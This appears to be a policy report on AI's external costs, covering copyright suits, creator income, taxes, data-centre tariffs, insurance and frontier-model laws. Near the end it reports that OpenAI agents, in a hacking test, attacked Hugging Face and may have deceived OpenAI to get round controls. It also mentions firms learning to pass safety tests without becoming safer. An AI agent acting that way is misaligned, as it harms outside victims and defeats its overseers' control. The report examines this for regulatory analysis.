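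Ross's tool only found passages in existing judgments and did not write anything. A chatbot has many more uses than Westlaw, so its developer can argue that it is not a direct competitor. That argument is weaker when the chatbot summarises this morning's news for someone who would otherwise have visited a newspaper's website.

American judges also disagree about whether to count lost licence fees as harm. In the first Ross ruling, the trial judge considered the effect on a possible market for training data (Sullivan and Seibel, 2025). Alsup and Chhabria refused to, reasoning that the argument is circular because developers need to buy licences only if the law already requires permission.

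A bigger decision is pending in New York, where authors and newspapers are suing OpenAI and Microsoft. Both sides have asked Judge Sidney Stein to rule without a trial, and he has accepted 56 briefs from outsiders (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*). The publishers' claims cover 10.8 million works (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). Copyright owners filed eight new AI lawsuits in November 2026.

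### What British and German courts have decided

In November 2025, courts in London and Munich disagreed on whether a model contains copies of the works it learned from. The photo agency Getty Images had sued Stability AI in London over its image generator. Getty dropped its main claim about training because it couldn't show that the training had happened in Britain. It then argued that the model itself was an illegal copy. The judge rejected that argument because the model did not store Getty's pictures, but later allowed Getty to appeal.

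A week later, a Munich court ruled for GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters. ChatGPT had reproduced the lyrics of nine well-known songs almost word for word in response to simple requests. The court held that OpenAI's models contained copies of the lyrics, and that the EU exception for data mining didn't cover them because storing a whole song goes beyond analysing it. OpenAI could appeal. The two rulings differ partly because GEMA could show that ChatGPT reproduced the lyrics.

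An appeals court in Hamburg ruled against the photographer Robert Kneschke in December 2025. The non-profit LAION had downloaded one of his pictures in 2021 to build a dataset for training image models. The terms of the website hosting the picture forbade automated downloading, but only in ordinary English. The court held that this was not a valid opt-out because software at the time couldn't reliably read it.

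Getty's difficulty shows how a developer can avoid a strict national law by training elsewhere. EU lawmakers anticipated this in the introduction to the AI Act, which says that developers who sell models in the EU should respect EU copyright rules wherever they train. *Justice Department sides with OpenAI in publishers' copyright fight* (Constantin, 2026) contrasts this with the American government's position. But the introduction is not binding in the way the Act's articles are.

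### Have creators lost income?

Generative AI has reduced demand for some people's work, although most of the evidence comes from freelancing and not from book or music sales. Xiang Hui and colleagues compared freelancers on Upwork in occupations exposed to AI, such as copy-editing, with those in less exposed ones, before and after the release of ChatGPT. Exposed freelancers got 2% fewer jobs a month and their monthly earnings fell by 5.2% relative to the others. Ozge Demirci and colleagues examined more than a million job posts on a large freelance platform. Posts for writing and coding jobs fell by 21% relative to posts for jobs that required manual skills, and posts for image work fell by 17% after image generators appeared.

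These comparisons are fairly convincing because they include a group that AI affected less. Surveys are weaker evidence. In a 2024 survey about AI by the Society of Authors, a British writers' union, 36% of translators and 26% of illustrators said they had already lost work. About 800 members replied, and those who had lost work may have been more likely to do so. CISAC, an international group of royalty collectors, published a study estimating that music creators could lose 24% of their revenue by 2028, but this is a forecast from an organisation that wants developers to pay.

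None of these figures measures how much income creators lost because developers trained on their work. A translator would lose the same customers to an equally good model trained only on licensed and out-of-copyright texts.

In an experiment, Tuhin Chakrabarty and colleagues asked trained writers and AI models to imitate the styles of 50 well-known authors in short passages. Expert readers strongly preferred the human writers' passages to those from ordinary chatbots. But when the researchers fine-tuned a model on an author's complete works, which typically cost $81 per author, the experts preferred the AI's passages. So copying an author's books to train a model can produce a better substitute for that author. The experiment didn't test whether people would buy a whole novel written this way, and most developers train on millions of works at once rather than on one author's.

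### Does training harm anyone's rights?

Developers compare training a model to a novelist's reading. Copyright law partly supports this comparison because it protects an author's expression, but not facts, ideas or style. Alsup wrote that the authors' complaint about competing books was no different from complaining that schools teach children to write well. Economists would usually treat sales lost to cheap AI novels as ordinary competition, like work a translator loses to software.

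The US Justice Department took the developers' side in the New York case on September 1, 2026. *United States files Statement of Interest in OpenAI lawsuits* (ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld, 2026) quotes the department as calling market dilution a "deeply flawed" theory, because a new work in the same genre doesn't infringe anything. The department wants courts to judge outputs separately, so a model that reproduces a song could still infringe. *U.S. Department of Justice Files Legal Brief Urging Court to Find AI* (Albanese, 2026) reports that the department also argues that only the largest companies could afford licences, and that paying for them would put American developers at a disadvantage.

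Creators answer that developers copy whole works for profit, at a scale no reader could match. Chhabria called the comparison with schoolchildren "inapt", because teaching children to write doesn't let one person produce countless competing works in almost no time. If model-written work leaves people with too little reason to create, developers also lose future training data.

The creators' argument is strongest where the AI product replaces the original work and soon needs more of it to learn from, as with news. It is weaker for a famous novelist whose readers want that author's next book. In either case, the harm to society depends on how much less people create as a result, which nobody has measured yet.

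### What would a levy pay each creator?

Suppose an AI company earns $20bn a year and must pay 5% of it into a fund for creators. That raises $1bn. If the fund spends 10% on administration, it has $900m to share. The payment depends mostly on how many people or works qualify:

| Who shares the $900m equally | Number | Payment a year |
|---|---|---|
| Books in the Anthropic settlement | 482,000 | $1,867 per book |
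| Professional creators (assumed number) | 3 million | $300 each |
| Works in the New York case | 10.8 million | $83 per work |
| Everyone whose online writing or pictures the company used (assumed number) | 500 million | $1.80 each |

A freelance writer who earned $40,000 a year and lost 5.2% of it, as in the Upwork study, would lose $2,080. A payment of $300 would replace about a seventh of that. Replacing all of it for three million creators would require a levy of about 35% of the company's revenue. A 5% levy on several companies with a total revenue of $100bn would pay each creator $1,500.

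The fund could also pay according to use, which would require deciding how much each work contributed to the model. Royalty collectors can count how often a radio station plays a song, but there is no agreed way to measure how much one book contributed to a model trained on trillions of words.

A levy on revenue avoids some of the Justice Department's objection, because a start-up with no sales would owe nothing. It also gives developers no reason to copy less, since they pay the same whether they train on one book or every book. That may be an advantage, because training on a book doesn't use it up, and society gains little from developers training on fewer books as long as people still have enough reason to write them. But a developer who gives away an open-weight model may have little revenue to share, even if the model competes with the creators whose work it learned from.

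## Can the costs be priced through taxes, tariffs or insurance?

A Pigouvian tax, named after Arthur Pigou, is meant to give companies a reason to do less harm, unlike a levy on revenue. The government charges a company for each unit of an activity, at a rate equal to the harm that one more unit does to other people. The company then gives up the activity wherever it is worth less than the damage, and officials don't have to tell it how to reduce the harm.

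A per-unit tax works best when every unit does roughly the same harm. A litre of petrol releases the same amount of carbon dioxide whoever burns it, but the harm from AI queries varies much more. Suppose one query in a million helps a swindler and does $1,000 of harm, while the rest do none. A tax of a tenth of a cent per query raises $1,000 from every million queries, which matches the harm. But a company that blocks the harmful query saves only a tenth of a cent in tax. A filter that blocks it at $200 per million queries would leave society $800 better off but the company about $200 worse off.

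A $1,000 charge on the harmful query alone would make the filter worth buying. But someone would have to find that query and prove what it led to, and the same problem makes lawsuits difficult. As a compromise, Faivre and Cen suggest taxing companies less if their systems do well on safety tests. That would restore some of the incentive, though companies might learn to pass the tests without making their products safer.

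Taxes also have practical advantages. Tax offices already have auditors, and even small companies know how to file a return. In the United States, Congress can pass a tax bill with a simple majority of the Senate, while most other bills need 60 of the 100 votes to get past a filibuster. The money could pay for regulators, but only if lawmakers earmark it. Faivre and Cen doubt that governments should tax every harm, because taxing discrimination or lost privacy suggests that some amount of it is acceptable. The same objection applies to taxing fake nudes.

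### A tax or a limit?

Governments can also limit an activity instead of charging for it. In 1974 the economist Martin Weitzman compared the two for a regulator who doesn't know how much it will cost companies to cut back. With a tax, the regulator sets the price of harm but can't be sure how much harm companies will cut. With a limit, it sets the amount but can't be sure of the cost. In the simplest version of Weitzman's result, the advantage of the tax over the limit is:

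σ²(c − b) / 2c²

Here σ² measures how uncertain the cost is, c is how quickly the cost of cutting harm rises with each further unit cut, and b is how quickly the damage rises with each further unit of harm. The tax is better if c is larger than b, and the limit is better if b is larger.

Suppose the first unit of harm costs companies either nothing or $10 to cut, with equal probability, and each further unit costs $1 more than the last. The regulator can tax each unit of harm at $15 or order companies to cut 10 units. Under the tax, companies will cut 15 units if the first one costs nothing to cut, but only 5 if it costs $10.

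| Average loss from not knowing the cost | Tax of $15 a unit | Order to cut 10 units |
|---|---|---|
| Every unit does $15 of damage | $0 | $12.50 |
| A unit does $15 of damage after 10 cuts, and $3 more for each cut fewer | $28 | $3 |

Telephone fraud is probably closer to the first row, since the thousandth victim loses about as much as the first. A strained electricity grid is closer to the second row, because the last few megawatts of demand can cause a blackout.

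*Prices vs. Quantities* (2026) makes a case for limits even when every unit does the same damage. It assumes a regulator who knows the average benefit of cutting harm and the likely range of costs, but not how the two are related, and who judges each policy by its worst possible outcome. If cutting harm is most expensive when it matters most, companies facing a tax will cut least then. A regulator who judges policies by their average results, as Weitzman's does, would give this possibility less weight.

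### When developers and regulators disagree about the risk

Guerreiro and colleagues study a regulator who doesn't know what a developer believes about its own product, whereas Weitzman's regulator doesn't know companies' costs. They start with a tax on realised harm, which makes the developer pay for the losses its product causes to other households. If the developer and the regulator agree about the risk, the tax works perfectly, because the developer's expected profit then equals the expected benefit to society.

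Suppose a product would earn its developer $100m. The regulator expects it to do $150m of harm, but the developer expects only $40m. The developer expects to make $60m after paying for the harm, so it releases a product that the regulator expects to leave society $50m worse off.

The regulator could instead charge $150m in advance, based on its own estimate of the expected harm. The developer would then keep the product off the market, no matter how safe it believes the product is. So a tax on expected harm can correct a developer's decision to release a product.

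The tax doesn't correct the developer's decision about how many people to test the product on first. An optimistic developer believes that a test will probably show the product to be safe, and that the regulator will then lower its estimate of the harm and reduce the tax. The developer therefore values the test more than the regulator does and wants to run it on more people. In the earlier beta testing example, where α was 0.5, the preferred number of testers grows with the square of the expected gain from a later release. If the regulator would choose 10,000 testers, a developer who expects twice the gain would choose 40,000.

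In principle, the regulator could charge more optimistic developers a higher tax per tester. But it can't observe how optimistic each developer is, and if it asks, they will all claim to be pessimistic to pay less. Under a single rate, the most optimistic developers will run tests that are too large and the least optimistic will run tests that are too small.

Guerreiro and colleagues find that a simpler rule solves the problem. The regulator permits a test on at most 10,000 people, then uses the results to decide whether to approve a full release or order the developer to withdraw the product. The same limit works for every developer, and the regulator doesn't need to know what any of them believes, because in the model they are all at least as optimistic as the regulator and want to test on at least 10,000 people. If a product looks safe enough at the start, the regulator skips the test.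 If a release can't be reversed, the regulator allows or forbids the product outright.

The rule also works when developers can't pay for all the harm they cause. In that case, a tax on realised harm fails even if everyone agrees about the risk. A tax on expected harm still leads to the right final release, but not the right test size.

The result rules out a fixed tax rate per user, but Guerreiro and colleagues acknowledge that a tax with a sudden jump could do as well as the limit. For instance, the government could take all the revenue of any developer that tests on more than 10,000 people, which would in effect limit testing to that number.

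A more serious weakness is that the model uses the regulator's beliefs to evaluate every outcome. If the developer is right and the regulator is too pessimistic, the same rule will keep useful products from people. The regulator also has to know how much a test of a given size is likely to reveal, but for a new kind of AI model it may have little more than a guess.

### Why Gans reaches a different answer

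*Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) is more favourable to taxes. In its model, scientists choose which of two competing technologies to improve, and industries choose which to use. Either technology may turn out to be harmful, and people find out only by using it. Gans shows that if the supplier of each technology pays a tax equal to the harm the technology is expected to cause, scientists and industries will make the choices that are best for society. The proof relies on a particular assumption about how the chance of success grows with the number of scientists.

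The models differ mainly in that everyone in Gans's works from the same probability of harm, while developers in Guerreiro and colleagues' can be more optimistic than the regulator, who doesn't know by how much. This disagreement matters because the developer also chooses how many people to test the product on. Gans's regulator sets the tax after the first period of use, when the evidence from that period is already available. The two papers are therefore more similar than they seem for products already on the market, since a tax on expected harm also works in the second period of Guerreiro and colleagues' model.

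Gans then makes the model more realistic by assuming that the regulator can tax a technology only once there is proof that it is harmful, and that a company can't pay more than its product is worth. Under these limits, liability does at least as well as a tax, a tax does at least as well as a ban on using the technology, and a ban on research does worst. Liability does well because it makes companies consider harm that nobody has yet proved, which the tax doesn't cover. Bans look better if the harm is so large that no improvement to the technology could make up for it.

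Neither paper tests its model on data. Which is the better guide probably depends on the product. Developers and regulators could agree fairly closely about a chatbot feature that millions of people have used for a year, but they are much less likely to agree about a new model's ability to help with a biological weapon.

### Electricity as a test case

Electricity is easier to price than most of AI's side effects because utilities already meter it. One main way data centres can raise other people's bills is by bidding up the price of power when it is scarce. Ohio and Virginia belong to PJM, the largest American grid operator, which holds auctions to make sure it will have enough power stations. PJM's independent market monitor estimated that existing and expected data centres added $9.3bn to the cost of the auction for the year starting in June 2025. Most of this money is a transfer to power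 producers rather than an externality.

Utilities can also make other customers pay for lines and substations that data centres asked for but don't fully use. To prevent this, Ohio's utility regulator, PUCO (2025), ordered AEP Ohio in July 2025 to create a separate tariff for data centres. Large new sites must pay for at least 85% of the capacity they have contracted for, even if they use less, for up to 12 years, according to Power Magazine's *Regulator Approves AEP Ohio's Landmark Data Center Tariff*. According to the law firm Vorys, the tariff applies to new loads of more than 25 megawatts (MW), and the previous minimum was 65%.

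A site that contracts for 100 MW and uses 60 therefore pays for 85. Suppose the equipment costs $100,000 a year for each megawatt of capacity, or $10m in total:

| Rule | Capacity the site pays for | Cost left for other customers |
|---|---|---|
| Pay only for what it uses | 60 MW | $4m |
| Old minimum of 65% | 65 MW | $3.5m |
| New minimum of 85% | 85 MW | $1.5m |

The utility's press release, *AEP Ohio Proposal on Data Centers to Protect Ohio Consumers Adopted by PUCO*, adds that the 12 years include four for a site to build up its demand. Smaller sites get more flexibility. Owners must show that they can afford the payments and must pay a fee if they cancel. Other large customers don't face these terms. According to EPRI, a power-industry research institute, the regulator justified this difference by saying that data centres bring "industry-wide risks" that other customers don't.

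The tariff gives companies a good reason not to exaggerate how much capacity they need, because it charges them for at least 85% of the capacity they contract for. A company that expects to use 60 MW would do better to contract for 70 MW than for 100 MW, since its minimum charge would then cover just under 60 MW. But the tariff gives companies little reason to save electricity. A site that has contracted for 100 MW can increase its use from 60 MW to 85 MW without paying any more for capacity, though it still pays for the power itself.

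AEP Ohio later said that the data centre projects waiting for a connection had fallen from about 30 gigawatts to 13. This suggests that many of the earlier requests were speculative, although some companies may have taken their projects to other utilities. No study seems to have measured the tariff's effect on household bills, and it may take years to find out because new sites are still building up their demand. The tariff also doesn't address higher prices in PJM's auctions.

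Some large customers opposed AEP's data centre tariff. *AEP Hits Record Earnings, Data Center Tariff Positions AEP for Even More* (2025), from the Ohio Manufacturers' Association, a lobby group, cites testimony by the association's own expert that the tariff could "create several billion dollars in new costs to customers". That could happen if guaranteed payments encouraged the utility to build more lines and other customers had to pay the 15% that those payments don't cover. The association also points out that minimum payments are raising the utility's revenue, but that alone doesn't show that households are worse off, because the extra money could be coming from data centres.

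Household bills can still rise for other reasons. In April 2026 Ohio's regulators let AEP Ohio collect another $11m for local distribution, after the company had asked for $97m. The regulators also added a minimum monthly charge for new data centres. The state's consumer advocate said customers would pay higher rates, according to WYSU's *State utilities commission approves AEP Ohio rate changes* (2026).

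In 2026 lawmakers in Virginia, which has more data centres than any other state, approved what Faivre and Cen believe is the first American tax tied directly to data centres' use of electricity. Unlike Ohio's tariff, a tax on use gives a company a reason to save power even when it needs all the capacity it reserved. But the money goes to the state, so household bills don't fall unless lawmakers spend it on lowering them. Virginia has also long exempted data centres' equipment from sales tax, which encourages companies to build there.

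Virginia has also adopted rules like Ohio's. In 2025 the utility Dominion proposed 14-year contracts with exit fees for its largest customers, according to EPRI. Regulators approved a version that November. It takes effect in 2027, so there are no results yet.

It is less clear than the political debate suggests that data centres were underpaying before these changes. In 2024 the Virginia legislature's research agency, JLARC, found that they were covering their share of costs under the existing rates, but warned that their growth would probably raise everyone's costs. A tax or tariff may therefore be more useful for preventing a future problem than for correcting past underpayment.

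Even a tax on metered electricity can fail to match the harm, because a kilowatt-hour does more damage on a hot afternoon, when the grid is near capacity, than at three in the morning. Faivre and Cen similarly note that a gallon of water matters more in a dry region than in a wet one. A rate that varied by time and place would follow the harm more closely, but companies would find it harder to plan for.

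### Taxing computing, tokens or automation

Proposals to tax AI because of job loss have a harder problem, which is that nobody meters layoffs caused by AI. Employers pay payroll tax on workers but not on software, so replacing a worker also cuts their tax bill. The most direct remedy would be a payroll tax on AI, but it is hard to say what an AI system's "pay" is. Faivre and Cen therefore consider several things that a government could measure instead:

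| What the government taxes | What it reaches | How companies could avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens, or spending on AI services | Use of models that companies buy from others | Build or run their own model |
| Purchases of computing time | Training and use on rented computers | Own the data centre |
| Electricity and water at data centres | All computing on the site | Move the site |
| Profits above a normal level | The companies that gain most | Report the profits elsewhere |

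In 2018, South Korea reduced a tax credit for companies that invested in automation. Journalists called this the first robot tax, although it did not tax automation directly. Faivre and Cen cite research suggesting that the policy may have been a cost-effective way to create jobs, but it applied mainly to factory machines.

A tax that matched the external cost of a layoff would rarely prevent one. In the earlier example, a firm replaced a translator who earned $60,000 with software costing $10,000, and the government lost $2,250 a year in payroll tax. A Pigouvian tax of $2,250 would add 22.5% to the software's price, but the firm would still save $47,750. The tax would have to exceed $50,000, five times the software's price, to save the translator's job. The 22.5% tax would also fall on an agency that kept all its translators and used the same software to check their work.

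Tokens are awkward to tax. A tax of $1 per million tokens would double the price of a model priced at $1 per million, but would add only 4% to the price of one priced at $25. The cheaper model doesn't necessarily replace fewer workers. Developers could also reduce the tax on the same answer by redesigning their software so that each token holds more text.

It is also uncertain whether AI will lower wages at all. *AI Deceleration (or Acceleration) by Taxation* (Choi and Connell, 2026) extends a standard economic model of automation to compare AI that mostly replaces workers with AI that mostly makes them more productive. A fixed tax that suits one case does a lot of damage in the other. The paper proposes a rule that taxes automation when real wages fall and subsidises it when they rise.

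A rule that taxed AI when average wages fell and subsidised it when they rose would save lawmakers from having to predict AI's effect on wages. But wages can fall because of a recession or a jump in oil prices, and the government would then be taxing AI for something it didn't cause. Average wages can also rise while translators' wages collapse, in which case the rule would subsidise the software replacing translators.

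The company that sends a tax to the government may pass the cost on to its customers. Economists call the final division of that cost tax incidence. A data centre that pays an electricity tax will probably charge more for computing, the AI company may then raise its own prices, and a small business that uses a chatbot may end up paying most of the tax. Higher prices help a tax reduce a harm that grows with use, by discouraging use, but they defeat the purpose of a tax meant to make AI companies share their gains with laid-off workers.

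The other common objection is that a company can train its next model in a state or country that doesn't tax computing. Customers are much harder to move, so supporters of token taxes want each country to tax the AI that people use there, wherever the model runs. Many countries already collect sales taxes on foreign digital services this way. But a business that runs an open-weight model on its own computers buys no tokens, so no seller can collect the tax.

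Faivre and Cen also expect AI companies to lobby for exemptions, and workers and households to find it harder to organise. They conclude that narrow taxes on specific harms are most likely to work. By that standard, data centres' use of electricity and water is a good candidate. A tax to pay for the effects of job loss might also be worthwhile, but to raise money rather than to correct companies' decisions.

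### How insurance turns a disaster into a yearly bill

Taxes work poorly for disasters that have never happened, because no one knows what rate to set. Compulsory insurance leaves that calculation to insurers, who lose money if they get it wrong. If a developer has a 1% chance each year of causing a $10bn disaster, an insurer that covers the whole loss must charge at least $100m a year to break even, and the developer must pay this premium even if the disaster never happens.

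This could help with judgment-proof companies. In the earlier example, precautions costing $50m a year cut the chance of a $10bn disaster from 1% to 0.2%, but a company with only $2bn in assets saved too little in damages to buy them. Compulsory insurance changes the company's choice only if the insurer can see the precautions and lowers the premium:

| $m a year | Without precautions | With precautions | Saving |
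|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance, company has $2bn | 20 | 4 | 16 |
| Full insurance, insurer checks precautions | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| Full insurance, insurer can't check | 100 | 100 | 0 |

In the last row, the company has even less reason to be careful than without insurance, because somebody else will pay for the disaster and the premium stays the same. Economists call this moral hazard.

### When do insurers make companies safer?

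In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) reviews insurers' record in other industries and applies it to the developers of the most capable models. Trout works for a company that insures AI and therefore has an interest in compulsory cover, though it did not fund the research.

Insurance has a mixed record of making people and companies more careful. In one American study, drivers who let their insurer monitor them became 30% safer, but they had volunteered and were already safer than average. Insurance against serious pollution, such as leaks from underground fuel tanks, seems to have made companies more careful, but insurance against frequent, minor pollution has sometimes made them more careless.

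Trout argues that insurers make the most effort when a single loss could ruin them. For small, common losses, they can sell cheap policies, wait for claims and adjust the price later. They can't wait for a claim that could ruin them, so they have to study that risk beforehand. They also look more closely at a few large customers than at thousands of small ones, because inspecting each small customer would cost more than it saved.

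Trout finds that the best results have mostly come from mutuals, which are insurers owned by their customers. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, American nuclear operators set up an organisation to inspect one another's plants, and a mutual that later used those inspections to set premiums. They did so because an accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them. However, the operators' existing insurance against harm to other people had not prevented the accident.

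Insurers can also save money by reducing claims without reducing harm. Trout cites research finding that cyber insurers hired lawyers who kept damaging information hidden. Hiding information is more tempting under negligence law, where a company can escape payment by concealing its carelessness, so Trout prefers strict liability. Insurers have particular trouble with deliberate crime. Someone who insures against kidnapping may become a more attractive target, and many of generative AI's harms also involve criminals.

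Trout compares two ways of making AI insurance compulsory:

| | Worse version | Better version |
|---|---|---|
| Who must buy it | Many developers and deployers | A few of the most advanced developers |
| What it covers | Many kinds of harm, mostly small | Named catastrophes, such as attacks with biological weapons |
| Minimum cover | About $100m | $2bn or more |
| Who may sell it | Almost any insurer | Financially strong insurers, and not the developer's own subsidiary |

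Under the worse version, large companies would insure themselves through subsidiaries, known as captives, and little would change. The problem with the better version is that nobody may be willing to sell the insurance. From conversations with insurers, Trout estimates that they would charge 6% to 10% of the maximum payout each year for a few hundred million dollars of cover, compared with usually less than 0.5% for ordinary cyber insurance. A $300m policy would therefore cost $18m to $30m a year. Trout expects the market to fail above about $500m.

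Governments would then have to encourage AI developers to form a mutual insurer, or threaten to make insurance companies provide the cover jointly. Trout accepts that stopping AI development merely because no insurance was available would be a bad outcome.

Even $2bn of cover might not be enough to make precautions worthwhile for a company. In the example above, a company with $2bn of its own and a $2bn policy could pay for $4bn of the $10bn disaster. If premiums just covered the expected payouts, the precautions would save the company $32m a year in premiums and damages, which is less than their $50m cost. It would need about $4.25bn of cover to break even on the precautions. A smaller policy could be enough if premiums were higher, but only if the insurer gave a large enough discount for taking the precautions.

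Critics such as Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff doubt that insurers can tell a safe AI developer from a dangerous one, since cyber insurers have struggled to do this with their customers. Trout replies that insurers can at least charge companies more for operating on a larger scale, which would discourage them from releasing products too widely. Insurers can also refuse to cover a company that lacks basic safeguards. But they have a poor record of anticipating new kinds of danger, including the attacks of September 11, 2001, and the long business closures during the Covid-19 pandemic.

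### What insurers cover now

Insurers are moving to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. Most policies written before ChatGPT don't mention AI, so a company could often claim for harm caused by its chatbot as it would for any other accident. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude claims involving AI. AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusions at that time. Since January 2026, insurers have been able to add standard wording that excludes generative AI from general liability policies.

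Insurers worry most that one fault in a popular model could cause thousands of claims at once. They can manage a large loss at one company more easily than the same mistake at 10,000 companies, because they count on most customers not making a claim in the same year.

Other insurers do cover AI. Since 2018, Munich Re has sold cover for AI systems that perform worse than promised. Newer firms, including Armilla, Testudo and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, where Trout works, sell insurance specifically for AI. Some of them test a system before they cover it, which gives its maker a reason to fix faults. There is little public evidence yet on how many claims these firms have paid or whether their customers have fewer accidents.

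These insurance policies mostly cover a business's own losses and its legal liability to others. If the courts don't hold a voice-cloning company liable for its customers' fraud, its insurer won't have to pay the victims, so the insurer has no reason to ask the company to check that people have consented to having their voices cloned.

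## How are developers of the most capable models supervised?

Taxes and insurance are poor tools for preventing the worst disasters, so some governments have begun to supervise frontier developers before anything goes wrong. These are the companies that train the most capable models, and laws usually identify them by how much computing power they use in training.

A lawsuit after a disaster comes too late if the company can't pay. Regulators also learn little from a clean record when disasters are rare. Suppose a careful industry has a 0.5% chance each year of causing a $100bn disaster, and a careless one has a 1% chance. The careful industry has a 95% chance of avoiding a disaster for ten years, and the careless one has a 90% chance. A regulator would be more likely to tell them apart by inspecting their precautions than by looking only at their records.

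Supervision can be cheap compared with the harm. If it cost each of ten developers $5m a year, it would pay for itself if it cut the yearly chance of that disaster by 0.05 percentage points. But nobody can measure how much a rule reduces that chance. Bengio and colleagues call this an "evidence dilemma", because governments that act early may get stuck with rules that don't work, while those that wait for proof may leave people exposed.

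### From publishing plans to blocking releases

Governments can choose from several tools, listed here from mildest to strictest:

| Tool | How it works | Where it exists |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | The developer publishes how it assesses and reduces dangers, then has to follow that plan | California |
| Incident reports | The developer tells officials when something goes badly wrong | EU, California |
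| Outside audit | An independent organisation checks the developer's claims | Proposed in Congress |
| Government testing | Officials test the model themselves | EU; voluntary in the US and Britain |
| Corrective order | Officials make the developer add safeguards or withdraw the model | EU |
| Power to block or license | Officials can stop a release, or nobody may release a model without permission | Proposed in the US Senate; China for public chatbots |

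Developers that publish a safety framework still decide for themselves what is safe enough, a decision that officials make under a licensing system. China's system of security assessments and registration comes closest to licensing, but it is aimed largely at forbidden content.

### The laws in Europe, California and New York

The EU's AI Act puts its strictest duties for general-purpose models on developers of models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has this risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level. It must also test the model, reduce the dangers it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026, and developers have until August 2027 to make older models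 comply.

The voluntary code of practice sets out how companies can comply with the Act. Companies that sign it send the EU's AI Office a safety report before they release a model, and usually bring in outside evaluators. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that they do.

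The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which has applied since January 2026, covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. That would take a hundred thousand modern chips about a month. All these developers must publish basic facts about a new model and report critical safety incidents. Those with more than $500m in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and explain any important change within 30 days. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, they must send the state a summary of any assessment of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally.

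SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1bn of damage, in a single incident. The harm must come from a model giving expert help with a weapon, escaping control, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. SB 53 therefore does not cover voice-clone fraud, even if the thefts add up to billions of dollars.

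New York's RAISE Act copies most of California's law but doesn't take effect until January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul had complained that the original bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), and the legislature agreed to bring it closer to California's. The main differences, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), are that New York is creating an office to supervise developers, which can add reporting requirements, and that large developers must disclose who owns 5% or more of them.

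| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| Revenue threshold for the main duties | None | $500m | $500m |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 2 to 15 days, under the code | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Deadline if people are in imminent danger | No separate deadline | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher | $1m per violation | $1m, then $3m for later violations |

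The EU could fine a developer with $20bn in revenue up to $600m, while California could fine it up to $1m per violation. The California penalty is too small to change an expensive decision, such as whether to delay a model.

Neither state sets a minimum level of safety, so a developer could write an undemanding framework and comply with it. Outsiders can still check a developer's conduct against its framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing a coding model without safeguards that the company's framework seemed to require. OpenAI replied that it had complied and that the framework's wording was ambiguous. A company that loses such a dispute may make its next framework vaguer.

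SB 53 also protects employees who warn officials about a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. This protection may matter more than the penalties, because employees can see what a company leaves out of its published reports.

### One incident under three sets of rules

The Hugging Face attack shows how differently these laws work. Suppose OpenAI realised on July 17, 2026, the day after Hugging Face announced the breach, that its agents were responsible.

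| Rules | Must OpenAI report the attack? | To whom? | First report due |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Yes, as a serious cybersecurity breach | AI Office | July 22 |
| California's SB 53 | Arguably not | Office of Emergency Services | August 1, if at all |
| New York's RAISE Act, if it had been in force | Arguably not | The new supervisory office | July 20, if at all |

The EU deadline for first reporting an incident depends on the type of harm. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. OpenAI's first report would have to cover the victims, the chain of events, the model involved and the company's response. The company would then send an update every four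 weeks, the first by August 19. If it resolved the incident on August 31, its final report, with an analysis of the causes, would be due by October 30.

OpenAI reported this attack to the AI Office. Bastians and Herbosch argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026) that the Act required this report but might not require companies to report future incidents.

In California, three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require at least a death or bodily injury. If a thief copied a developer's most dangerous model and nobody was hurt, the developer would not have to report the theft to the state.

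The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such deception and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, doubt that the attack meets every part of this definition. The agents may have deceived OpenAI, or they may just have used every available means to finish their task. The condition about testing is probably met, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking ability, not to provoke deception. The condition about catastrophic risk is the hardest to meet, because the attack injured nobody and did limited financial damage.

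Arnold and Llerena object that the law shouldn't require reports only of incidents that show a higher risk, because officials need a report to find out whether the risk is higher. Even when developers must report an incident, California's form requires little more than the date, a short description and the reason the incident qualifies. A wider duty could overwhelm officials with trivial reports, but developers could report urgent incidents immediately and minor ones in periodic batches.

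Another weakness of the deadlines is that, in both states, they start running when the developer learns about the incident. OpenAI learned about this one from its victim. A company that monitors its agents poorly will discover fewer incidents and so have fewer to report.

### What have regulators done so far?

The Commission first used its new powers in late August 2026. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that it asked developers of some of the most advanced models how they protect their models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release. It separately asked more than 30 companies about copyright. The Commission can fine a company that ignores two formal requests. It can also test a model, order changes and, as a last resort, fine a company for breaking the rules.

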